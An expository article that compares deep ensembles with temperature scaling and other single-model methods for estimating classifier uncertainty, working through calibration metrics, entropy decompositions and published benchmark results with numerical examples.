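# Temperature scaling and deterministic single-model uncertainty estimation as alternatives to ensembles

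## What an ensemble measures and what it costs

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal, normally outputs a probability for every class. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how far users can rely on these probabilities and how they can recognize inputs that a network handles badly. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed getting better estimates by training several networks of the same design from different random starts and averaging their predicted probabilities. Together the networks form a deep ensemble, and each network is called a member. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, calls deep ensembles its de facto gold standard.

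Training and running five networks takes about five times as much compute as one, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need only one network and one pass through it. Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's confidence with a single number. Deterministic uncertainty methods score how unfamiliar an input looks, often using the network's internal features. A substitute can match an ensemble on one test and fall well short on another, often because the tests measure different things.

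### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 does not change the answer but raises the confidence to 0.87, so confidence depends on the overall size of the logits.

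Training tends to push that size upward. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n inputs and yᵢ its true class. If the top class in the example is the right one, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14, although the network is no better at telling the classes apart. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use this to explain overconfidence. A large network eventually classifies almost every training example correctly, and from then on the easiest way to lower the loss is to become more confident, so its confidence rises faster than its accuracy on new inputs. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its NLL on test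 images got worse while its error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. In their experiments, greater depth, greater width and weaker regularization (the penalties that hold a network's weights down) were all associated with greater overconfidence, though the researchers did not claim to have shown causation.

Overconfidence is common, but a user should not assume it of any particular network without checking. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image classifiers and found that several newer families, including vision transformers, had much more trustworthy confidence than the models of 2017. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three still newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt correctly classified 86.2% of the test images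 in ImageNet, a standard dataset with a thousand classes, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.094 on average. An older vision transformer classified fewer images correctly, 81.8%, but had an average gap of only 0.038.

### How a deep ensemble works

The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues starts from one network design and one training set. The user creates M copies of the network, five by default, and gives each its own random initial weights. Each copy then trains separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order. At prediction time the user runs the input through every member, applies softmax to each member's logits, and averages the resulting probabilities:

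p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

The original recipe also included adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed copies of the training examples. This step helped on some datasets, but the recipe's inventors judged it not strictly necessary.

Members trained on identical data can differ enough to be worth averaging if they start from different random weights. Older ensembles, such as random forests, often also give each member its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with deep networks and got worse results, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and deep networks do better with more. Gillis and Trappenberg give the common explanation for why random starts are enough. A large network has many settings of its weights that fit the training data about equally well, separated by regions where the fit is poor, and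 different starts lead to different settings. Two members can therefore give the same answers on the training set and still disagree on an input whose answer the training set does little to determine. Averaging lowers confidence on inputs where the members disagree and preserves it where they agree.

Whether this diversity is really what makes ensembles better, or whether a single larger network would gain as much, is a matter of dispute.

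### What it costs

An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs, M stored sets of weights, and M forward passes (runs of an input through a network) for every prediction. Since the members never interact, a laboratory with enough machines can train them all in parallel in the time it takes to train one, but the total computation is still M times larger.

The ImageNet experiment of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gives an idea of the return on that spending.

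| Members (and multiple of single-network cost) | Classification error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Going from one network to five lowered the NLL by 0.150, with more than half of that coming from the second member. Going from five to ten lowered it by only a further 0.020, which is a fair reason to stop at about five. The table is weaker evidence that one network could not do the same job with less compute, because the confidence of the single network in the top row was not corrected. Fitting a single temperature may have been enough to produce part of the fall in NLL. Later researchers therefore compared calibrated log-likelihoods, measured after giving each method its own best temperature.

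An ensemble of M networks is trained only once, but its extra forward passes recur with every prediction, and its extra weights have to fit in the memory of whatever device runs it. Several kinds of ensemble reduce only some of these demands. A snapshot ensemble saves several versions of one network during a single training run, but still runs all of them at prediction time. Monte Carlo dropout trains and stores one network, but runs it many times per prediction with random units switched off. A method that needs one network and one forward pass removes nearly all of the extra computation and memory, which makes it attractive for very large models and for devices that must answer quickly. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at equal computation where possible, since much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with M times the training computation.

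### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty in a prediction comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same sort would not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Each measurement is slightly different, and the hundredth is as noisy as the first. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. His example is a classifier trained on a hundred pictures of dogs and one of a cat, which does badly on cats and would improve with more cat pictures.

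Jain and Bates (2025) point out in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more training examples similar to the uncertain cases, while high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to collect new information about each case. For example, a second sensor might resolve an image that would stay ambiguous however many similar images the model trained on.

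An ensemble offers a way to put numbers on the two. The starting point is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes have equal shares. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction divides exactly into two terms:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement

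The mean entropy of the members' predictions serves as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the remainder, their disagreement, serves as the epistemic part and is called mutual information. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that this split applies a classical result in information theory to ensembles. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) developed the same kind of split for Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed setting.

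Suppose three ensemble members classify an input that belongs to class A or class B, and assign A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The averaged probability is 0.7, which gives an entropy of 0.611 nats. The members' individual entropies are 0.325, 0.500 and 0.673, with a mean of about 0.500. The disagreement is the entropy of the average minus this mean, or 0.111 nats. If all three members had assigned A a probability of 0.7, the averaged prediction and its entropy would have been the same but the disagreement would have been zero, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

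Disagreement also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how two distributions differ) from the members' predictions to the ensemble's. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues summed these divergences instead of averaging them, so their disagreement score is M times as large for an ensemble of M members.

The split is useful, but it is what Gillis and Trappenberg call "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data", because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the kind of model and the features it receives. They also report a criticism that the disagreement term understates epistemic uncertainty when members are individually unsure. Two members that give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a disagreement of 0.368 nats. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the disagreement is only 0.020 nats, although the members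 still choose opposite classes. This criticism seems weaker if one cares about the probabilities themselves, which are close together in the second case, than if one cares about the final answers.

More seriously, disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all members share. If every member gives A a probability of 0.99 and the right answer is B, the disagreement is zero. We should expect such errors because the members have the same design and learn from the same examples, including the same wrong labels and gaps. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and showed it letters from NotMNIST. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1.

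Jain and Bates examined how much of the epistemic uncertainty an ensemble leaves out. An ensemble varies only the randomness of training, but a different sample of training data would also have produced a different network. They retrained networks from different random starts and on randomly reweighted versions of the data, then divided the resulting disagreement between the two causes. In their experiments, the randomness of training accounted for the larger part, which helps explain why ensembles work so well with a single dataset. But their theory assumes that the chosen kind of network can represent the true probabilities, and an error shared by all the retrained networks would not appear in either part.

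### The measures

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The most widely used measure of it is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

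ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) · |accuracyⱼ − confidenceⱼ|

Suppose one bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.85. Another bin holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.08. The first bin is overconfident and the second is underconfident, but both gaps add to the ECE.

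ECE has well-known weaknesses. It considers only the probability of the top class, and the result changes with the choice of bins. Minderer and colleagues warn that estimates of it can be strongly biased. A useless model can also have a perfect ECE of zero, for example by predicting 0.5 for every input on a task with two equally common classes.

NLL does not have that last weakness, because it rewards a model for putting high probability on the right class as well as for being calibrated. It punishes confident errors severely: a probability of 0.5 for the true class costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, and the cost has no upper limit. The Brier score is gentler. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where tₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and K is the number of classes:

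Brier score = (1/K) Σₖ (tₖ − pₖ)²

NLL and the Brier score, for which lower is better, are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Minderer and colleagues explain that training on NLL guarantees calibration only at the minimum of the loss and with unlimited data, so a real network, which overfits a finite sample, can still be miscalibrated.

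AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The positive cases might be wrong predictions or inputs of a kind absent from training. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability in a set would leave it unchanged but could ruin their calibration.

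### What the estimate is for

Uncertainty estimates have at least three uses, and the result of comparing an ensemble with a single network can depend on which use the experiment tests.

Some users need calibrated probabilities. A doctor weighing the harm of a treatment against the chance of a disease uses the probability itself, so about one in five patients given a 20% probability should have the disease. The relevant measures are NLL, the Brier score and ECE.

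Other users want to catch the model's mistakes. In selective prediction, they accept its confident answers and pass the doubtful ones to a person. This works if wrong answers tend to receive lower confidence than right ones. Even a consistently overconfident model can do it well if someone sets the confidence threshold based on observed results. The usual measures are AUROC, with wrong predictions as the positive cases, and accuracy among the predictions the user accepts.

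Spotting unfamiliar inputs, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is a separate task. Researchers test it by mixing two datasets. For example, they might train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, add photographs of house numbers to the test images, and compute the AUROC of a score that should be higher for the house numbers. This AUROC does not measure the classifier's accuracy on its own ten classes.

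Experiments do not always separate catching mistakes from spotting unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their digit classifiers on a mixture of digits and letters and plotted accuracy among the predictions above each confidence threshold. The ensemble remained accurate where Monte Carlo dropout made many confident errors. Every letter counts as an error in this test because the classifier can only answer with a digit, so the result reflects both abilities. It does not show how much of the ensemble's advantage would remain on digits alone.

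High entropy can correctly warn of a likely mistake and still be a false alarm for someone looking for inputs from outside the training data. For example, a carelessly written digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is entirely familiar, but the best prediction gives each a probability close to 0.5. In an ensemble, every member's prediction for this digit should have high entropy, and the members should disagree little. They are more likely to disagree about a strange symbol. A single softmax network makes only one prediction, so it has no disagreement to measure, and its entropy can be equally high in both cases.

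## How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence after training has finished. The user divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, and then applies the softmax as usual:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. With T = 0.5, the logits double and the confidence rises to 0.87. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. As T grows, the class probabilities become equal, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at a given temperature occupies each of its states. In language models, temperature is the setting that makes generated text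 more or less random.

Temperature scaling does not require the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the total gives the same result, so a user can rescale a model that returns only probabilities. They also show that temperature scaling makes the smallest change to a prediction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that gives it the new level of entropy.

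### Fitting the temperature

To choose T, the user takes labeled examples that the network did not train on, runs each through the network once, and stores the logits. The user then picks the T that gives the lowest NLL on these examples. The network's weights stay fixed.

It is easier to do the mathematics with β = 1/T. The loss on one example with true class y is −βz_y + log Σₖ exp(βzₖ), and its derivative with respect to β is −z_y + Σₖ pₖzₖ. Averaging over the n examples and setting the result to zero gives the condition that the best temperature satisfies:

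(1/n) Σᵢ z(i, yᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ(xᵢ) z(i, k)

Here z(i, k) is the logit of class k for example i, and pₖ is the probability of class k after scaling. The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is what that average would be if the true classes occurred with probabilities pₖ. An overconfident network puts too much probability on the classes with the highest logits, which makes the right side too large. Raising T moves probability to classes with lower logits until the two sides are equal.

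Suppose a two-class network produces logits of 2.197 and 0 on each of 100 held-out inputs, giving a confidence of 0.9, but classifies only 70 of them correctly. The average true-class logit is 0.7 × 2.197 = 1.538, while the model's probabilities imply an average of 0.9 × 2.197 = 1.977. A temperature of 2.59 lowers the confidence to 0.7, at which the two averages are equal. The NLL falls from 0.765 to 0.611.

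The second figure is also the entropy of a 0.7 to 0.3 split, because at the best temperature the NLL on the held-out examples always equals the average entropy of the scaled predictions. Before scaling, the average entropy in the example was 0.325, less than half the NLL.

The condition applies only to averages over the whole held-out set, so overconfidence on some inputs can offset underconfidence on others, and calibration within each group of similarly confident predictions is not guaranteed. The condition also does not quite guarantee that average confidence equals accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro report that choosing T to make those two equal instead has been competitive with minimizing NLL.

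Fitting β is computationally easy. The loss is convex in β, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and Guo and colleagues needed only about ten iterations and a fraction of a second. A poor implementation can still produce a bad fit. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested several implementations on 1,365 classification problems and found that the code released with the 2017 work often failed to converge. On average, that code raised the NLL by 0.028, while a sounder implementation lowered it by 0.015. The original programmers have since fixed the problem.

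If the network classifies every held-out example correctly, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the scaled probabilities become 0 and 1. Mattei and Loureiro observe that this would be right for a noiseless task that the network had learned perfectly, but that the held-out set is more likely to be too small. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a small amount of smoothing to the fit. A large network also classifies almost all of its training data correctly, so those data are no use for choosing T.

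### From Platt scaling to deep networks

The idea is much older than deep learning. In 1958 the statistician David Cox tested whether binary predictions were calibrated by multiplying their log-odds by a fitted number. A value of 1 meant that the predictions needed no correction. In 1999 John Platt used a similar method to get probabilities from support vector machines, classifiers whose scores are not probabilities. He passed each score z through a fitted logistic curve, σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This method is now called Platt scaling. With two classes, temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero and a is 1/T.

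Guo and colleagues extended the one-parameter version to any number of classes and tested it on 19 combinations of dataset and network, covering photographs, house numbers, news articles and film reviews. Each dataset had separate training, validation and test sets, which for CIFAR-100 held 45,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images. They trained each network normally, fitted T on the validation set, and measured ECE on the test set with 15 bins.

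| Data and network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 6.2% | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.329 | 0.210 |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 27.8% | 0.165 | 0.013 | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 22.3% | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| 20 News, averaging network | 20.1% | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.795 | 0.739 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations. The exception was a set of Reuters news articles, where ECE was already below 0.01 and rose very slightly. Temperature scaling did better than most of the more complicated methods. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed among similar predictions, lowered the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 0.027, but it changed some of the predicted classes and raised the error rate from 27.8% to 34.8%.

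These results made temperature scaling the standard correction, but on ImageNet it lowered NLL by only 0.030. The five-network ensemble of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues lowered it by 0.150, although they used a different network, so the comparison is only a rough indication of how much improvement temperature scaling misses.

### How much rescaling current networks need

Nearly all the networks of 2017 needed a temperature above 1. Many current vision networks need one below 1 because they are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images and tested on the rest. The ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the older vision transformer, so ConvNeXt was slightly better calibrated after scaling despite starting out worse. The Swin Transformer hardly improved.

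Two 2026 studies of brain scans also found underconfidence. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), the average fitted temperature was 0.62, and scaling lowered the ECE from about 0.07 to 0.016–0.020. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports temperatures of 0.58–0.68 for networks trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the right class slightly below 1 to discourage extreme confidence. Scaling reduced the ECE in eight of nine runs, such as from 0.062 to 0.031 for a large vision transformer. But the networks were 98–99% accurate on the validation scans, and the test scans were harder, so the fitted temperatures made the test predictions too confident.

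However, newer designs are not always underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet and a vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. Both models were more than 97% accurate and needed a temperature of about 2. How a model is trained seems to matter at least as much as its design.

An ECE of 0.06 to 0.09 before scaling is about as high as what Guo and colleagues measured on ImageNet in 2017, so current networks still need temperature scaling. However, they are now often underconfident rather than overconfident. This counts against forbidding temperatures below 1 as a safeguard for small validation sets, since underconfident networks need a temperature below 1. Smoothing the fit seems a better safeguard.

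### What one number cannot do

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number. This leaves their order unchanged, so the predicted class and the accuracy never change. Ensembles often improve accuracy because combining predictions can correct the mistakes of individual members, but temperature scaling cannot provide this gain.

With two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged. Confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature. If a clinic sends the fifth of cases with the lowest confidence to a doctor, it will send the same cases before and after scaling, and the AUROC for catching mistakes will be identical. Scaling can, however, change which cases exceed a fixed confidence threshold such as 0.9.

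With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change the order of inputs by confidence, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and another has 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14. The second has the higher confidence at first, but at T = 2 the confidences become 0.57 and 0.53, so the first is now higher. These swaps happen mainly between inputs whose confidences were already close, so they do little to show which answers are wrong. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports a negative result for temperature scaling and gives a similar explanation, that moving probability between answers cannot create a signal that separates right from wrong.

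An ensemble can give different probabilities for two inputs that a single temperature-scaled network treats identically. In the earlier example, the three members gave class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.7. Scaling the first member alone with a temperature of 2.59 lowers its 0.9 to 0.7, matching the ensemble. On a second input where all three members give 0.9, the ensemble also gives 0.9, but the scaled network again gives 0.7, because its logits and T are the same for both inputs.

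Temperature scaling cannot separate two kinds of input to which a network gives the same probabilities. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, a single network gives class A a probability of 0.9 for both kinds, while an ensemble gives it 0.7 for the first and 0.9 for the second. If the two kinds are equally common and the ensemble's probabilities are correct, A is the right answer for 80% of the inputs. The best temperature, about 1.59, turns every 0.9 from the single network into 0.8. The scaled network and the ensemble are then both perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the ensemble has a lower NLL (0.468 versus 0.500) because it gives the two kinds of input different probabilities.

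Statisticians split the expected NLL, or any other proper scoring rule, into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error comes from probabilities that do not match observed frequencies. Refinement error is what remains when they do match, and it is smaller for a model that separates easy cases from hard ones. The gap of 0.032 in the example is all refinement error. Berta and colleagues note that no correction applied to a model's output probabilities can reduce refinement error, however complicated the correction is. This is a good reason to compare a scaled network and an ensemble by NLL and not by ECE alone. It also means that a single network can narrow this kind of gap only if training improves its predictions or if it uses something besides its output, such as its internal features.

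### Richer corrections

Within the calibration part of the loss, a single temperature may still be too simple. A network might be overconfident about cats and underconfident about trucks. Vector scaling handles this by giving each class its own multiplier and its own offset, which makes 2K parameters for K classes. Matrix scaling goes further and computes each new logit from all the old ones:

p = softmax(Wz + b)

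Here W is a K × K matrix and b is a list of K offsets. Temperature scaling is the case where b is zero and W has 1/T along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction of this linear form that never changes a predicted class.

Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters with 100 classes and over a million with 1,000. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 validation images for CIFAR-100, and matrix scaling overfitted them. On the test images, it raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255 and its error rate from 28% to 39%. On ImageNet, the fit did not converge. Vector scaling did about as well as temperature scaling, but only because its fitted multipliers were nearly equal, which made the two methods almost the same.

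Berta and colleagues argue that researchers drew too strong a conclusion from this failure. Even in a simple problem, where the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution and the classifier is a logistic regression, the exact correction generally includes squares and products of the logits. A single temperature usually can't express that correction, so the choice of method depends in practice on whether there is enough data to fit a better one.

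Structured matrix scaling first applies temperature scaling and then adjusts the result with a multiplier for each class, cross-effects between classes, and an offset for each class. Each of these three groups of adjustments has a penalty that grows with its number of parameters and shrinks as the held-out set gets larger. With little data, the penalties keep the adjustments close to zero, so the result is nearly plain temperature scaling.

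The tests used seven kinds of model on 65 tabular datasets, with three splits of each dataset, and also used stored logits from image networks. The table gives the change in test NLL, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Test | Temperature scaling | Structured matrix scaling | Matrix scaling without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,365 tabular experiments, average | −0.015 | −0.021 | +0.064 |
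| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | −0.149 | −0.155 | −0.146 |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | −0.602 | −0.608 | +35.361 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | −0.134 | −0.273 | +8.204 |

On the tabular data, only structured matrix scaling beat every other method by a statistically significant margin. Temperature scaling was statistically indistinguishable from no correction. Five of the seven kinds of model were not neural networks, so this is weaker evidence against using temperature scaling on neural networks.

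The image results are more relevant here, and they show a much smaller gap between temperature scaling and the richer methods. The richer method helped LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, a great deal. But for the ten deep networks tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, temperature scaling alone achieved at least 93% of the improvement of the best structured method. It seems that adjusting a single number provides most of the benefit that an output correction can give a deep image classifier. The logits came from designs of about 2017, so richer methods could still help newer networks more.

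Other corrections reshape the confidence curve without treating classes separately. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that only go up, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve. Hekler and colleagues found that both beat temperature scaling on ImageNet for all six network designs. On four medical datasets, the smallest with only 780 images, temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods. Overfitting could plausibly explain the reversal, but the study did not test this.

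A third group of methods gives each input its own temperature, often computed by a small extra network from the logits or features. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use a simpler rule with only two parameters:

T(x) = a · (1 − q(x)) + b

The quantity q(x) is the share of held-out examples with confidence no higher than that of x. If a and b are both 1, the most confident inputs keep their probabilities, while the least confident get a temperature close to 2. The rule varies the temperature because a single temperature leaves uneven errors. The largest measured gaps between confidence and accuracy were among the least confident predictions on standard datasets, and among predictions of medium confidence when some classes were much rarer than others. The rule's reported calibration error is lower than that of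 earlier post-hoc methods on images, text and medical scans.

This rule also depends only on the network's output. With two classes, an input with lower confidence gets a higher temperature, which lowers its confidence further, so the inputs' ranking by confidence stays the same. In the two-input example, both inputs have a confidence of 0.9 and would get the same temperature. A temperature computed from internal features could in principle separate them, but the function that computes it would have to be fitted to do so on a small held-out set.

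### When people disagree about the label

Most datasets give each input one label, often the majority vote of several people, but some images are ambiguous. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) examines how well probabilities scaled with a temperature fitted to single labels match the spread of human answers. It uses CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgments per sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other.

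Dogah tested nine configurations: three sizes of ResNet on the images, and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. For each, he fitted one temperature to single labels and another to human distributions, then used the Brier score to compare both with human distributions that neither fit had used. His Brier score sums the squared differences over the classes instead of averaging them. The temperature fitted to single labels did worse in all nine cases, by 0.002 to 0.003 for images and 0.045 to 0.134 for language. The temperature fitted to human distributions was always higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Isotonic regression left similar gaps, so the problem is not specific to temperature scaling.

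Tao and colleagues explain why the error goes in this direction. Suppose 70% of people call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog. The majority label is "cat" for every image of this kind, so the NLL keeps improving as the predicted probability of "cat" rises toward 1, even though only 70% of people agree. Ambiguous images therefore lower the fitted temperature. In a small artificial dataset with one ambiguous group, temperature scaling lowered the ECE measured against majority labels from 0.033 to 0.011. It raised the ECE from 0.063 to 0.096 when measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers.

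The language figures in Dogah's study probably overstate the effect of the labels. He fitted his two temperatures on different examples and with different losses, and on one part of ChaosNLI the models chose the right one of three answers only 50–53% of the time. Tao and colleagues fitted both kinds of temperature on the same examples. They found Brier gaps of 0.017 and 0.020 for two language models on ChaosNLI, well below Dogah's range, and about 0.002 for their ResNet on CIFAR-10H, which agrees with his. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, but the effect has the same direction in both.

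For the ResNet, fitting the temperature to majority labels gave 2.03, and fitting it to the human label distributions gave 3.18. Measured against randomly drawn human labels, the ECE was 0.043 at a temperature of 2.03 and 0.015 at 3.18. Letting the temperature vary by input while keeping the majority labels did not help (ECE 0.044). Replacing each majority label with the answer of one randomly chosen annotator also lowered the ECE to 0.015, and this requires only one answer per image. A single answer is a noisy label for any one image, but over thousands of images the answers occur in the right proportions.

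When only majority labels are available, Tao and colleagues mix each label with a small, equal probability for every class. The amount depends on the network's average uncertainty about the labeled class. This lowered the ResNet's ECE to 0.016. An ensemble has no obvious protection against this problem, since all its members learn from the same majority labels.

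## A temperature-scaled model against an ensemble on familiar data

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared their ImageNet ensemble with an unscaled network, so it is unclear how much of the ensemble's advantage would remain after temperature scaling the network. The cleanest test uses new inputs of the same kind as the training data, because shifted data introduce other problems.

### One temperature for each method

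Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that log-likelihoods are only comparable at each method's best temperature, because otherwise the ranking of methods can depend on their initial temperatures. Their ImageNet example uses test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over randomly cropped and flipped copies of a test image. When each of ten ensemble members received a different random crop, the error rate fell from 20.9% to 20.2%, but the log-likelihood before temperature scaling got worse. After scaling, the augmented ensemble also had the better log-likelihood, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.793 against 0.805 without augmentation.

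Their measure, the calibrated log-likelihood, is the average log-probability of the true class at the best temperature T*:

CLL = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; T*)

Higher is better. Its negative is the NLL after scaling, for which lower is better.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no validation set for fitting T*, and taking one from the training set would leave less data for training. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set randomly in half, fitted the temperature on each half, and measured the log-likelihood on the other, so they never scored an image with a temperature fitted to it. They averaged the results over five such splits.

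This works for a benchmark, but someone deploying a model usually has to hold back some training data. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) tested the effect of holding back different amounts, using images, molecules, tabular data and news texts. Holding back 1–5% of the data usually worked best. Larger shares made the models worse by leaving less data for training. An unscaled ensemble has the small advantage of needing no held-back data for calibration.

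### What scaling and averaging each improve

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, divide the expected value of any proper score into three parts: calibration error and two components of refinement error. Let s be the model's prediction for an input, c the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same prediction, and q the true class probabilities given everything in the input. For NLL the split is:

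E[NLL] = E[KL(c ‖ s)] + E[KL(q ‖ c)] + E[H(q)]

Here E is the average over inputs, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is entropy. The first term is the calibration error. The second is the information lost when the model gives the same prediction to inputs with different true probabilities. The third is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model predicted q exactly.

The single network in the earlier example gives class A a probability of 0.9 for two equally common kinds of input, whose true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.9. Its NLL is 0.545, of which 0.044 is calibration error, 0.032 is lost information, and 0.468 is irreducible uncertainty. The best temperature removes only the calibration error. For the two-class Brier score, the three terms are the averages of (s − c)², (c − q)² and q(1 − q), respectively.

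Charpentier and Fernandes Machado calculate that if half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but loses information that adds 0.16 to its Brier score. In their simulations, correcting the outputs left this kind of loss almost unchanged, while giving the model a second input variable reduced it substantially.

Refinement error can account for most of the loss. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a small numerical example in which a classifier's log-loss of 1.12 consists of 0.29 calibration error and 0.83 refinement error. Even perfect recalibration would leave about three quarters of that loss. Calibrated log-likelihood therefore mostly measures refinement, plus any miscalibration that a single temperature cannot correct.

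Averaging can reduce refinement error because the members make different mistakes. Fredsgaard and Schmidt give the general relation:

ensemble loss = average loss of the members − ambiguity

For NLL, the ambiguity is never negative, and it is zero when all members give the true class the same probability. For the three members that give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average NLL is 0.415 and the ensemble's is 0.357 if A is correct. If B is correct, the average is 1.474 and the ensemble's NLL is 1.204.

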